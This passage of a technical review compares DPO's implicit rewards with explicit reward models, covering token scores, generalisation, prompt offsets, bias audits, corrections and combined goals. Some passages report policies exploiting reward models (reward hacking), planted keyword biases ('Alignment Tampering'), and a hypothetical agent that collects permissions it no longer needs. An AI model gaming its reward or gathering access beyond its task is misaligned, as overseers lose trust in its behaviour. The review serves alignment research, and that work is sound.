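Math-Shepherd also needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version brought no further gain, though Yuan and colleagues warn that these labels are noisy. The test measures how well a model chooses good solutions, so it doesn't show whether the lowest-scoring step contained the mistake.

Training the model to score solutions with DPO or cross-entropy made it worse at solving problems. By itself, it solved 45.2% of the problems before this training, 25.8% after DPO, and 28.6% after cross-entropy. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization produced the model that was worst at scoring, but it was the only method tested that improved problem-solving, to 46.6%. If the policy and the reward were the same object, a model that scores solutions better should also solve problems better. The two abilities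 probably differ because the loss doesn't constrain solutions outside the data.

### Token scores as rewards

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these scores in online reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, starts with two copies of the same language model, one as the policy and one as the scoring model, and repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong.
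2. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The scoring model gives every token its log-ratio score.
4. The scoring model trains on the new marks, which apply to whole answers.
5. The policy trains on the sum of two signals. One adds up the scores from the current token to the end, and the other is the program's mark. PRIME compares both with the policy's other answers to the same problem.

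The baseline used the same kind of training but only the program's marks. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the baseline. PRIME also reached the baseline's training reward in 40% of the steps. According to Hugging Face's *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, the final model needed no separate reward-model data, while a comparable Qwen model used 618,000 examples.

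Updating the scoring model was essential, because a fixed one, trained in advance on extra answers, gave worse results. PRIME therefore brings back a separate learned reward, but this reward keeps changing during training, like the one in Inverse Preference Learning.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller gains. It compared PRIME, on four models, with GRPO trained only on the program's marks. PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher on two Qwen models, and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on two Llama models.

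Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, give an example that contrasts with the altered salary. In two solutions to a school maths problem, one right and one wrong, a DPO model gave its highest scores to line breaks rather than to the important numbers. They propose Q-RM, a separate model that learns from the same pairs but uses its raw logits as scores, without a reference policy. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each kind of score, using PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH.

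| Source of the reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model for whole answers | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| Implicit process reward model | 47.0% | 46.7% |
| DPO token scores | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Q-RM | 52.6% | 53.3% |

Reinforcement learning with DPO's token scores worked better than with a whole-answer reward under one algorithm and worse under the other. Plain DPO, with no reinforcement learning, reached 49.0%, so training on the scores gave no improvement over it. The scoring models stayed fixed here, which PRIME's results suggest is a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues also found that DPO's scores ranked whole answers more accurately than Q-RM's but led to a worse policy, so accuracy on whole answers is poor evidence that a model assigns credit to the right tokens.

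### Rankings that change during training

*Se-DPO*, from August 2026, tracked the absolute value of each token's score while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 2,000 comparisons. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were also in the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

This matters to anyone who uses scores to give some tokens more weight in the DPO loss. *Se-DPO* calculates such weights with a small network that takes as input the size of a token's score and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. One version fixes the weights early in training, while the other lets them keep changing.

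| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard | DPO | Weights fixed early | Weights updated throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from PairRM | 30.4% | 31.2% | 42.6% |
| Labels from ArmoRM | 36.2% | 38.3% | 43.3% |

Developers should therefore keep recalculating the weights or, like SePO, take them from a model that has finished training. The experiment doesn't show which is better, because its fixed weights came from about 4% of the way through training, when the scores were still close to zero and probably mostly noise.

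Updated weights also lowered scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10. The ArmoRM model scored 6.9, compared with 8.2 for DPO. The PairRM model's score fell too, and its weakest categories were reasoning, coding and mathematics. SePO was also weak in mathematics and coding, so concentrating on a few tokens may be a poor fit for tasks where every step has to be right.

*Se-DPO* suggests that high scores for line breaks are characteristic of early training, because the rankings stabilize later. But it compares each ranking with the one at the final checkpoint, so the agreement has to become perfect by the end, and even a stable ranking can be wrong.

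### Checking the scores against marked errors

The most direct test uses ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. Its F1 score, out of 100, combines how often a method finds that step with how often it recognises a fully correct solution. Gao and colleagues tested DPO scores, an implicit process reward model, Q-RM and their own method, IPVRM. For the implicit methods, they summed the log-ratios within each step, which worked better than using the cumulative score.

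| Scoring model | DPO | Implicit process reward model | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

DPO's scores find some errors, and they find more with the larger Qwen model. But they are unreliable, and testing how well they choose whole solutions doesn't reveal this. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO and IPVRM were almost equal at picking the best of several solutions (46.7% and 46.8%). The solutions in ProcessBench are also formatted differently from the ones the scoring models trained on, which probably lowers all the results.

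IPVRM uses the same log-ratios as DPO but trains them differently. DPO fits only their total over a whole answer, which can leave the credit for each token undetermined. IPVRM takes the average log-ratio up to each token and trains it to predict whether the answer will turn out right. Giving more weight to early tokens raised the smallest Qwen model's F1 score from 39.1 to 40.1.

Even a perfectly accurate score of this kind would measure the chance that a particular model succeeds from that point, not whether the step is correct. A valid step that the model can't continue correctly would score badly, and a mistake that it usually corrects later would barely lower the score.

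## Testing the implicit reward as a judge of whole answers

The implicit reward should be better at ranking whole answers than at scoring single tokens, because the DPO loss trains the reward's total over all the tokens in an answer. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, left open how well it would perform on unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model.

In the usual test, researchers train two copies of the same language model on the same comparisons, one as an explicit reward model and the other with DPO. Both are trained with the same logistic loss on the difference between two scores. Both models then score pairs of answers they haven't seen. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. The test pairs can be in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data,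 or out-of-distribution, meaning they have different kinds of prompts or answers from a different writer. Accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs matters more in practice, because a policy's answers change as it trains.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) made an early comparison of DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, using summaries of Reddit posts and the same order of training data for both. The implicit reward was less accurate on held-out pairs at three model sizes, with four random seeds. The paper suggested that DPO's loss might be harder to optimise because it applies to every token and uses a difference of log-probabilities, while the explicit model's loss applies only at the end of the answer.

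### A small gap that appears on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They used six preference datasets, covering chat, summaries and answers written with the help of web search. They trained each of three language models separately on three of these datasets, and tested each trained model on the five datasets it wasn't trained on. The table averages accuracy over the three training sets.

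| Model | In distribution: implicit | In distribution: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma, 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The implicit reward and the explicit reward model did equally well on familiar data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the comparisons. The explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data, although its average lead was only about 3 points and its largest was 7.

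The six datasets differ in many ways, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same people. In another, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, but replaced the answers with ones from Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit model in both tests. They also used each to label new pairs for further DPO training. The policy trained on the implicit reward's labels had a win rate of 11.1%, compared with 13.9% for the one trained on the explicit model's labels.

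However, after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the implicit version of the smallest model was about a point more accurate than the explicit version on two of the five other datasets. It also scored 60.1% on *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of test pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, while the explicit version scored 56.3%. With the other two training sets, the explicit version scored 6 to 7 points higher on *RewardBench*.

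### How one update changes the score of another answer

The gap is puzzling because the two models share their network, data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace it to the one remaining difference, how each model turns the network's hidden states into a score.

An explicit reward model processes the whole answer, then computes a score as the dot product of the final hidden state and a learned list of weights. An implicit reward model uses the hidden state before each token to predict that token. Its score is the sum, over all tokens, of the log-ratio between the token's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model.

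To see what this changes, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden states fixed and ask how one training step on a comparison affects the score of some other answer. For the explicit model, the change is

change in score = c · h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the final hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers, and c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on how wrong the model was. The words themselves don't appear. If the network represents two answers with the same meaning by similar hidden states, raising the score of one raises the score of the other.

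For the implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Each pairing contributes the dot product of two hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same, but it can be negative if they differ, particularly when each would be a likely choice in the other's place, as most synonyms would. The probabilities of the possible next words must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely takes probability from "certainly".

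For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the only possible answers are "yes", "no", "certainly" and "nope". Training consists of one comparison, in which a person preferred "yes" to "no". In the explicit model, the hidden state after each answer is a single number that measures agreement: 1 for "yes", −1 for "no", 0.9 for "certainly" and −0.8 for "nope". The weight on this number starts at 0. In the implicit model, the four words start out equally likely and the hidden state before the answer is 1. The learning rate and β are both 1. After one training step, the scores are as follows.

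| Answer | In training | Explicit score | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Preferred | 1 | 0.438 |
| no | Rejected | −1 | −0.562 |
| certainly | Not seen | 0.9 | −0.062 |
| nope | Not seen | −0.8 | −0.062 |

The explicit model already ranks "certainly" above "nope". The implicit model gives them the same score, and it has slightly lowered the score of "certainly", even though that word means the same as the preferred answer. More training on this comparison wouldn't help, because each step changes only the logits of "yes" and "no".

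Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-word answers and fixed hidden states. The implicit model has 50% accuracy on pairs of words that weren't in the training data, however long training lasts. The explicit model can rank these pairs correctly if the hidden states arrange answers by meaning.

### Paraphrased agreement

Real networks also update their hidden states, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with ordinary training. They took 120 prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement and wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree. They trained four small language models on 80 of the prompts to prefer agreement, then replaced the answers with paraphrases.

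Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%.

A score of 2% is much worse than guessing, so failing to recognise new words can't be the implicit models' only problem. The way the answers open may explain the result. Two of the four rejected answers began with "My judgement", and both of the new answers that agreed began with "My response would be". The new answers that disagreed began with "I lean toward", which no rejected answer had used. In the example above, one step that rejects an answer opening with "My" would lower that word's logit by 0.5 and leave the logit of "I" unchanged, so a new answer opening with "My" would start 0.5 behind. If this is the cause, different paraphrases could have given a much less extreme result, but the implicit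 models would still have been scoring answers by the wrong words.

### Rewording, translation and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the held-out answers. Other test pairs covered mathematics and code, and the first mathematics set and the code pairs came from *RewardBench*. Each test set had about 200 pairs, so gaps of a few points mean little.

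| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics, first set | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better whenever the subject stayed the same, and the implicit models did as well or better when it changed. Razin and colleagues do not explain the second result.

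These figures support the surface-token explanation less directly than the agreement experiment does. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of model, 6.5 and 6.7 points, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. Most of the gap between the two kinds already existed on the held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues argue that this fits their account, because a held-out answer also expresses familiar kinds of content in new words. That is reasonable, but it means the paraphrased pairs add little evidence.

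After training on 1,000 mathematics comparisons from RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored 97% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On the other mathematics set, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. The implicit models had scored 73.7% on that set after training on general instructions, so training on mathematics made them worse at it. On code, the implicit models again beat the explicit models, by 74.0% to 60.4%.

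Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. After adjustment for differences in scale, the explicit models' scores were further apart in every category. Earlier theoretical work found that wider separation makes reinforcement learning easier, because a policy learns little from answers with nearly equal scores.

### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues attributed the gap to judging answers being easier than writing them, since an implicit reward model is also a policy and so would have to learn both. Razin and colleagues show that an implicit model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while making correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as before training. With a margin of 0.05 and β = 0.01, that factor is 148. A model that originally found a correct answer once in a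 billion attempts would still almost never find one.

They confirmed this with a puzzle in which a model must find a route through a network of ten points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, yet the implicit model produced no correct routes. Its accuracy also fits the surface-token explanation, because every route uses the same ten labels and there are no synonyms to confuse the model.

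This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation as an account of ranking accuracy. Their explanation could still account for why two-stage training often produces better policies, since a policy has to write the answers.

Two other explanations concern how the score is calculated. The implicit reward depends on hidden states from the middle of the answer, which may be misleading, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The pattern remained when Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model on the average of all the answer's hidden states, and when they trained an implicit model without a reference model.

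Another variant scores an answer by the probability that the language model replies "Yes" when shown the question and answer and asked whether the answer is correct. This score is also the probability of a word, but the model assigns it after reading the answer. The variant scored 100% on the paraphrased agreement test and 66.7% on the paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs, about the same as the ordinary explicit models.

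### Where implicit scores do well, and attempts to repair them

Implicit rewards do well on some benchmarks. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can detect small errors in content when the worse answer has the more appealing style. DPO models did better on it than comparable explicit reward models, and one of the best explicit models had only 46.6% accuracy when style was misleading, worse than guessing. DPO models also did well on most of *RewardBench*, except on test sets from older work. Both benchmarks mostly evaluate finished models from different developers, so differences in training data may account for some of these results.

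Using a DPO model this way requires the right reference model. *RewardBench* found that substituting a similar but different one reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, and some developers don't document which reference they used. When the reference is missing, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1 for every answer, so the score is the trained model's log-probability. Ten DPO models on *RewardBench* became clearly less accurate without their references. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues' test without a reference, because they also left the reference out during training.

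Implicit scores are also adequate when the answers resemble the training data. In 2026, Gao and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several solutions to mathematics problems. The same model had written both these solutions and the training solutions. The table compares DPO's implicit reward with Chen and colleagues' separate scoring model, Q-RM, and Gao and colleagues' own method, IPVRM.

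| Accuracy of the chosen solutions | DPO | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 26.3% | 27.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 46.7% | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.7% |

DPO stayed within a point of Q-RM on every model, whereas on ProcessBench it was usually further behind.

The two alternatives in the table, Q-RM and IPVRM, repair the implicit reward in different ways. Chen and colleagues designed Q-RM to take a token as part of its input before scoring it, as an explicit reward model does with a whole answer. IPVRM keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every point in the solution. Giving more weight to the later points helped with picking whole solutions, raising the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 45.2% to 46.5%. Yuan and colleagues found that collecting more solutions to each problem improved their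 implicit model more than adding problems did.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys other approaches, including DICE, which subtracts a length penalty from the implicit reward. It also covers the endogenous reward, which uses no comparisons and is computed by applying the inverted soft Bellman equation to an ordinary language model's logits. In Gao and colleagues' test with the 8-billion-parameter model, using this reward to pick solutions gave a correct one 40.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for DPO.

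*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a harder test, which measures how well a reward model can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Language models wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then four prompts that each suit one of the answers. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone preparing legal documents, and a chatty one suits a workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers in the same order, so it would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best answer 25% of the time.

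| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B, explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3, 8B, DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, endogenous reward | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, asked whether the answer is good | 66.8% | 43.8% |

The DPO model's scores are close to those of a judge that ignores the prompt. The two Tülu models are finished models that share a starting network, so this comparison is less controlled than Razin and colleagues'. The prompts and answers also came from language models rather than real users. The test was also hard for explicit reward models, and the best of the 24 systems ranked only 70% of pairs correctly.

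### Why scores don't carry over from one prompt to another

All these tests compare answers to the same prompt because scores for different prompts may not be comparable. A constant added to the scores of all answers to one prompt cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so comparisons within a prompt can't determine that constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against treating it as an absolute measure. This limit applies to both kinds of model, but in different ways.

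In an explicit reward model, the loss doesn't determine the constant, so its value depends on where training started and how the network generalises. The constant may happen to reflect how good the answers to a prompt are overall, but there is no guarantee that it will.

An implicit model fixes the constant at a value that removes this information. The implicit reward is the true reward minus the soft value of the prompt, apart from any error in training. Suppose β = 1 and each prompt has two answers, equally likely under the reference policy. If the answers to a request for a poem have true rewards of 5 and 3, their implicit rewards are 0.566 and −1.434. Answers to a request for help with a crime, with true rewards of −3 and −5, have the same implicit rewards.

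This makes a fixed threshold unsafe. Because probabilities add up to 1, the average of exp(implicit reward/β) over the reference policy's answers is 1 for every prompt. So at least one answer to each prompt must score zero or more, even if every answer is harmful. A developer who blocked only answers with negative scores would let through the answer worth −3.

One way to determine the constant is to collect comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model allows such comparisons. The paper also proves that they can make labels more reliable, because the two answers tend to differ more in quality. Suppose scores vary around each prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages vary by the same amount. The expected gap is then 1.13 for two answers to the same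 prompt and 1.60 for answers to different prompts. However, people may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a mediocre medical answer, and they may end up judging the prompts instead.

An explicit reward model can learn directly from such comparisons. An implicit reward needs a separate estimate of each prompt's value, because on its own it can't score every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another.

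Gao and colleagues add a term of this kind when they update their scoring model during reinforcement learning. They measure p, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and add log(p/(1 − p)) to the score before comparing the score with the right-or-wrong mark. If 80% of attempts succeed, the term is 1.39. They want training to concentrate on surprising results, such as wrong answers to easy problems, but the term also supplies the missing information about the prompt.

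Developers who only have comparisons between answers to the same prompt can still measure an answer against a fixed alternative. For instance, they could score a plain refusal to that prompt and flag any answer that scores lower. Both scores include the same unknown constant, which cancels, so the check depends only on whether the model ranks the two answers correctly.

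## Checking and correcting a model trained without a separate reward

Besides using a reward model to rank answers, developers can search it for biases before they train a policy, train several to see where they disagree, add a penalty to the reward, change the balance between goals, or reuse the reward to train a new policy when conditions change. After DPO or Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), they have a policy, the preference comparisons, and often a reference policy. They can still do much of this work, but usually later, and some obvious substitutes for the reward model give wrong results.

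### Searching a reward model for biases

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have 256,000. Because every token is scored, researchers don't have to guess in advance which words a model might favour.

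Christian and colleagues also had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that website visitors had compared in 1.8 million pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have taught the models to avoid the term altogether. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but a gap this large is worth investigating before anyone trains a policy.

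Other audits find flaws in longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, and biases towards the styles of particular language models.

A reward model is easy to test, even if nobody understands how it works, because it returns a number for any answer. Defenders of direct methods reply that it is still an opaque network, and these audits support them, since the flaws were in leading models. The main limit of testing is that nobody can score every long answer. Christian and colleagues therefore used an optimization method to look for high-scoring ones, and many of the answers it found weren't grammatical.

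### Running the same search on a policy

Christian and colleagues describe the lack of a reward model to inspect as a drawback of DPO. They tried ranking words by the log-probabilities of fine-tuned language models instead, but common words like "The" and "A" came out near the top.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's corrects for common words and gives the implicit reward divided by β, but it can also give nonsense a high score. Suppose training raises the probability of "Freedom" from 0.1 to 0.5, and that of a stray piece of computer code from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The log-ratios are 1.6 and 6.9, so the code has the higher implicit reward, although neither model is likely to write it.

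Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, deal with this by weighting the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ (π + π_ref) log(π/π_ref).

"Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the code about 0.000000003. To test the formula, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words about authority. The weighted score found those words better than the other measures they tried. But it measures how much behaviour has visibly changed, so it is near zero for any answer that both models rarely write. With an explicit reward model, researchers can discover that a rare harmful answer would be rewarded before any policy learns to write it.

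The log-ratio also doesn't show the preferences a model inherits from its starting model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama favour words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favour words about relationships, such as "love". When they trained reward models from both starting points on the same comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the difference. In a DPO model, a preference that training leaves unchanged has a log-ratio of zero, so it doesn't appear in the implicit reward even though it still affects the answers. Developers therefore also have to examine the policy's answers.

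Searching for a specific bias is simpler. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one with a keyword that training had made the policy favour and one without it. The DPO model's implicit reward was higher for the answer with the keyword 74.4% of the time, so the test found the bias. Four outside reward models more often gave the higher score to the answer without the keyword.

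The remaining disadvantage is that developers can run these tests only after they have trained a policy. If the model is not yet deployed, they can discard it and train again. The delay is more serious for an agent that acts on real systems during training.

### Correcting a bias

With an explicit reward model, developers can sometimes fix a flaw directly. Fein and colleagues used a small amount of labelled data to reduce simple biases by changing the reward model's internal activity after training. Other biases were harder to reduce this way. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers and identified six features that a policy might exploit. It then used these features to create new training data, which reduced bias in three reward models.

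A better reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on examples of how an earlier policy had exploited it. When a new policy was trained on the corrected model, its results on an outside evaluation improved and then got worse, while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits it found were ones the earlier policy hadn't used.

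A correction can create a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens to discourage long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right, neither of which happened without the penalty.

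Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or made the policy worse. This is true even if the testers know the true reward of every answer, because the trained policy will write answers that differ from those in the set. Tests on the policy's own answers can distinguish these outcomes if they track several biases, and this holds for DPO as well as for two-stage training. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had worked.

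Inspecting a reward model before training the policy helps developers find flaws, but it can't show that the policy will be safe. Developers need to test the final policy whichever method they use, which reduces the advantage of having a separate reward model.

DPO can also include a penalty if developers can calculate it from the answer. To train for the reward minus c times the answer's length, they can use

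loss = −log logistic( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) + c (length⁺ − length⁻) ).

Suppose c is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, so the last term is 1. If the true rewards also differ by 1, the loss fits people's choices best when the two implicit rewards are equal, so the longer answer gains nothing. Changing c means training the policy again, as it does in two-stage training. However, this penalty covers only the recorded answers, whereas reinforcement learning applies it to whatever the policy writes. The safety constraint that Gong and colleagues added to CPL has the same limit.

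### Using several models to measure uncertainty

Developers can train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the comparisons don't provide enough information to judge a case. When the models disagree, developers can give the policy the lowest of the models' scores or a reduced score.

Barla and colleagues' PEPO does this without reward models by combining several copies of the policy. But the copies all start from the same language model, so they can agree because they inherited the same preferences. Explicit reward models can come from different model families, because combining their scores doesn't require a shared vocabulary, though developers need to put the scores on a common scale first.

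Agreement between different models isn't proof either. In *Alignment Tampering*, the policy's biased answers were also its better ones. Three reward models designed to be robust, including one that averages the weights of several networks, gave the biased answers higher scores on average. Each model's scores may have reflected quality accurately, but choosing the highest-scoring answers would still have strengthened the bias.

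### Combining and rescaling goals

Separate rewards make it easy to change priorities. With one reward for helpfulness and another for avoiding harm, developers can reweight the two, add them and train again. Supporters of direct methods reply that developers can also add log-ratios while the model generates text, without further training. Adding them works for complete answers but generally not token by token.

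The two-token example shows why. Suppose AA, the most helpful answer, is also harmful, so it scores −2 on a second goal, while every other answer scores 0. Adding these scores to the original rewards gives 0 for AA and AB and 1 for BA and BB. With β = 1, the best policy for the combined reward starts with A 26.9% of the time.

Now suppose a developer has two DPO models, each trained perfectly on one goal, and adds their log-ratios at every token.

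| First token | Helpfulness log-ratio | Harm log-ratio | Sum | Combined probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.194 | −0.323 | −0.129 | 46.7% | 26.9% |
| B | −0.240 | 0.244 | 0.003 | 53.3% | 73.1% |

The combined policy opens with A far too often because each model's log-ratio is based on that same model choosing the second token. The helpfulness model's score for A includes the benefit of usually continuing to AA, while the harm model's score is based on usually avoiding AA. The combined policy instead chooses each second token half the time.

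Adding the scores of complete answers avoids this error. A developer can generate many answers from the reference policy, add each answer's two implicit rewards, and choose one answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its total divided by β. With enough samples, this gives the correct 26.9%. But it requires much more computation and fails in practice if the reference policy almost never writes a good answer.

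Rescaling has the same problem. Doubling the log-ratios of complete answers is equivalent to halving β. In the original example, doubling them at each token instead raises the chance of opening with A from 60.7% to only 70.4%, while the best policy for β = 0.5 opens with A 79.0% of the time. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique that exaggerates the difference between two models' logits to reveal rare behaviour. Users have to tune its strength carefully because too much exaggeration makes the text incoherent.

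These techniques are still useful for quick experiments. A developer who wants to rely on the combined model should test it as a new policy, because models that perform well separately may not perform well when combined.

### When conditions change

A reward describes what people want, while an advantage also depends on what will happen next. If a new limit cuts off every answer in the original two-token example after one token, the true reward for the first token is 0 for both A and B. The best policy now chooses each half the time, but a developer who reuses the implicit reward gets a different policy.

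| Reward for the one-token task | A | B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Implicit reward | 0.194 | −0.240 | 60.7% |

The implicit reward favours A because A used to lead to AA, but that continuation no longer exists. If the developer had used β = 0.1 throughout, the policy would choose A more than 99.9% of the time for no reason.

A real agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose a coding agent has learned to run slow tests first because the results help it fix errors later. In a new system that discards the results, running the tests wastes time, but the implicit reward still favours it. The same problem could lead an agent to collect permissions or information it no longer needs.

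Developers can reuse the implicit reward to train a policy with a different reference model or a different β, as long as answers still end in the same places. The implicit reward equals the true reward plus V(s') − V(s), and in text these extra terms cancel over a complete answer. They don't cancel when an answer ends early. They also cause errors when a tool or environment responds differently than before, because the score for an action includes the value of the state it used to lead to.

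An explicit reward model can have the same problem. If it learned only from complete answers, its score for A alone would be an extrapolation. In robotics, a reward model usually scores each step, which helps. But if people judged segments by regret, that reward model has learned an advantage and will fail in the same way.

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) keeps more of the information needed to recover the reward than DPO or CPL do. Its Q-function also gives V, so developers can subtract the next state's value from Q to get the reward. In the example, this correctly gives 0 for both A and B. Developers have to use the old environment's transitions, and the result is only as accurate as the reward IPL learned. A DPO model doesn't determine V, so developers would have to supply it themselves.

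### Going back to the comparisons

Another reply is that developers can still examine the comparisons. They can read them, count how often the longer answer won, or check whether a particular word makes an answer more likely to win. These checks take little effort and can reveal a bias before any training, so they are worth doing with every method.

However, the comparisons alone don't show what a model will learn from them. Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons and got different values. A dataset may also not cover the situation that matters, in which case the model's behaviour there depends on how it generalizes.

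Developers can also address several of the problems above by training a reward model later. The new model can score other systems' answers, provide one of several goals, or train a policy for new conditions. For the one-token task, developers would also need to collect some comparisons of first tokens. But the reward model is a different network and may generalize differently from the DPO policy, so testing it doesn't show what the existing policy learned.

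This option also depends on who has the data. An outside auditor may receive a model's weights without the comparisons, or without the exact reference model. Two-stage training doesn't solve this by itself because few reward models have been public, as Christian and colleagues point out.

### Reconstructing an objective from behaviour

An auditor without the preference comparisons can try to infer the objective from the model's answers, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing a trained model's answers with those of its starting model. It fits a score that ranks the trained model's answer higher in each pair. The score is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's hidden states. The method estimates a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set, and a wider distribution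 means the evidence leaves more uncertainty about them.

In theory, this method recovers the implicit reward. Suppose an auditor sees two answers to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, and knows that one came from the trained policy and the other from the reference policy. The log-odds that y₁ came from the trained policy are

log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

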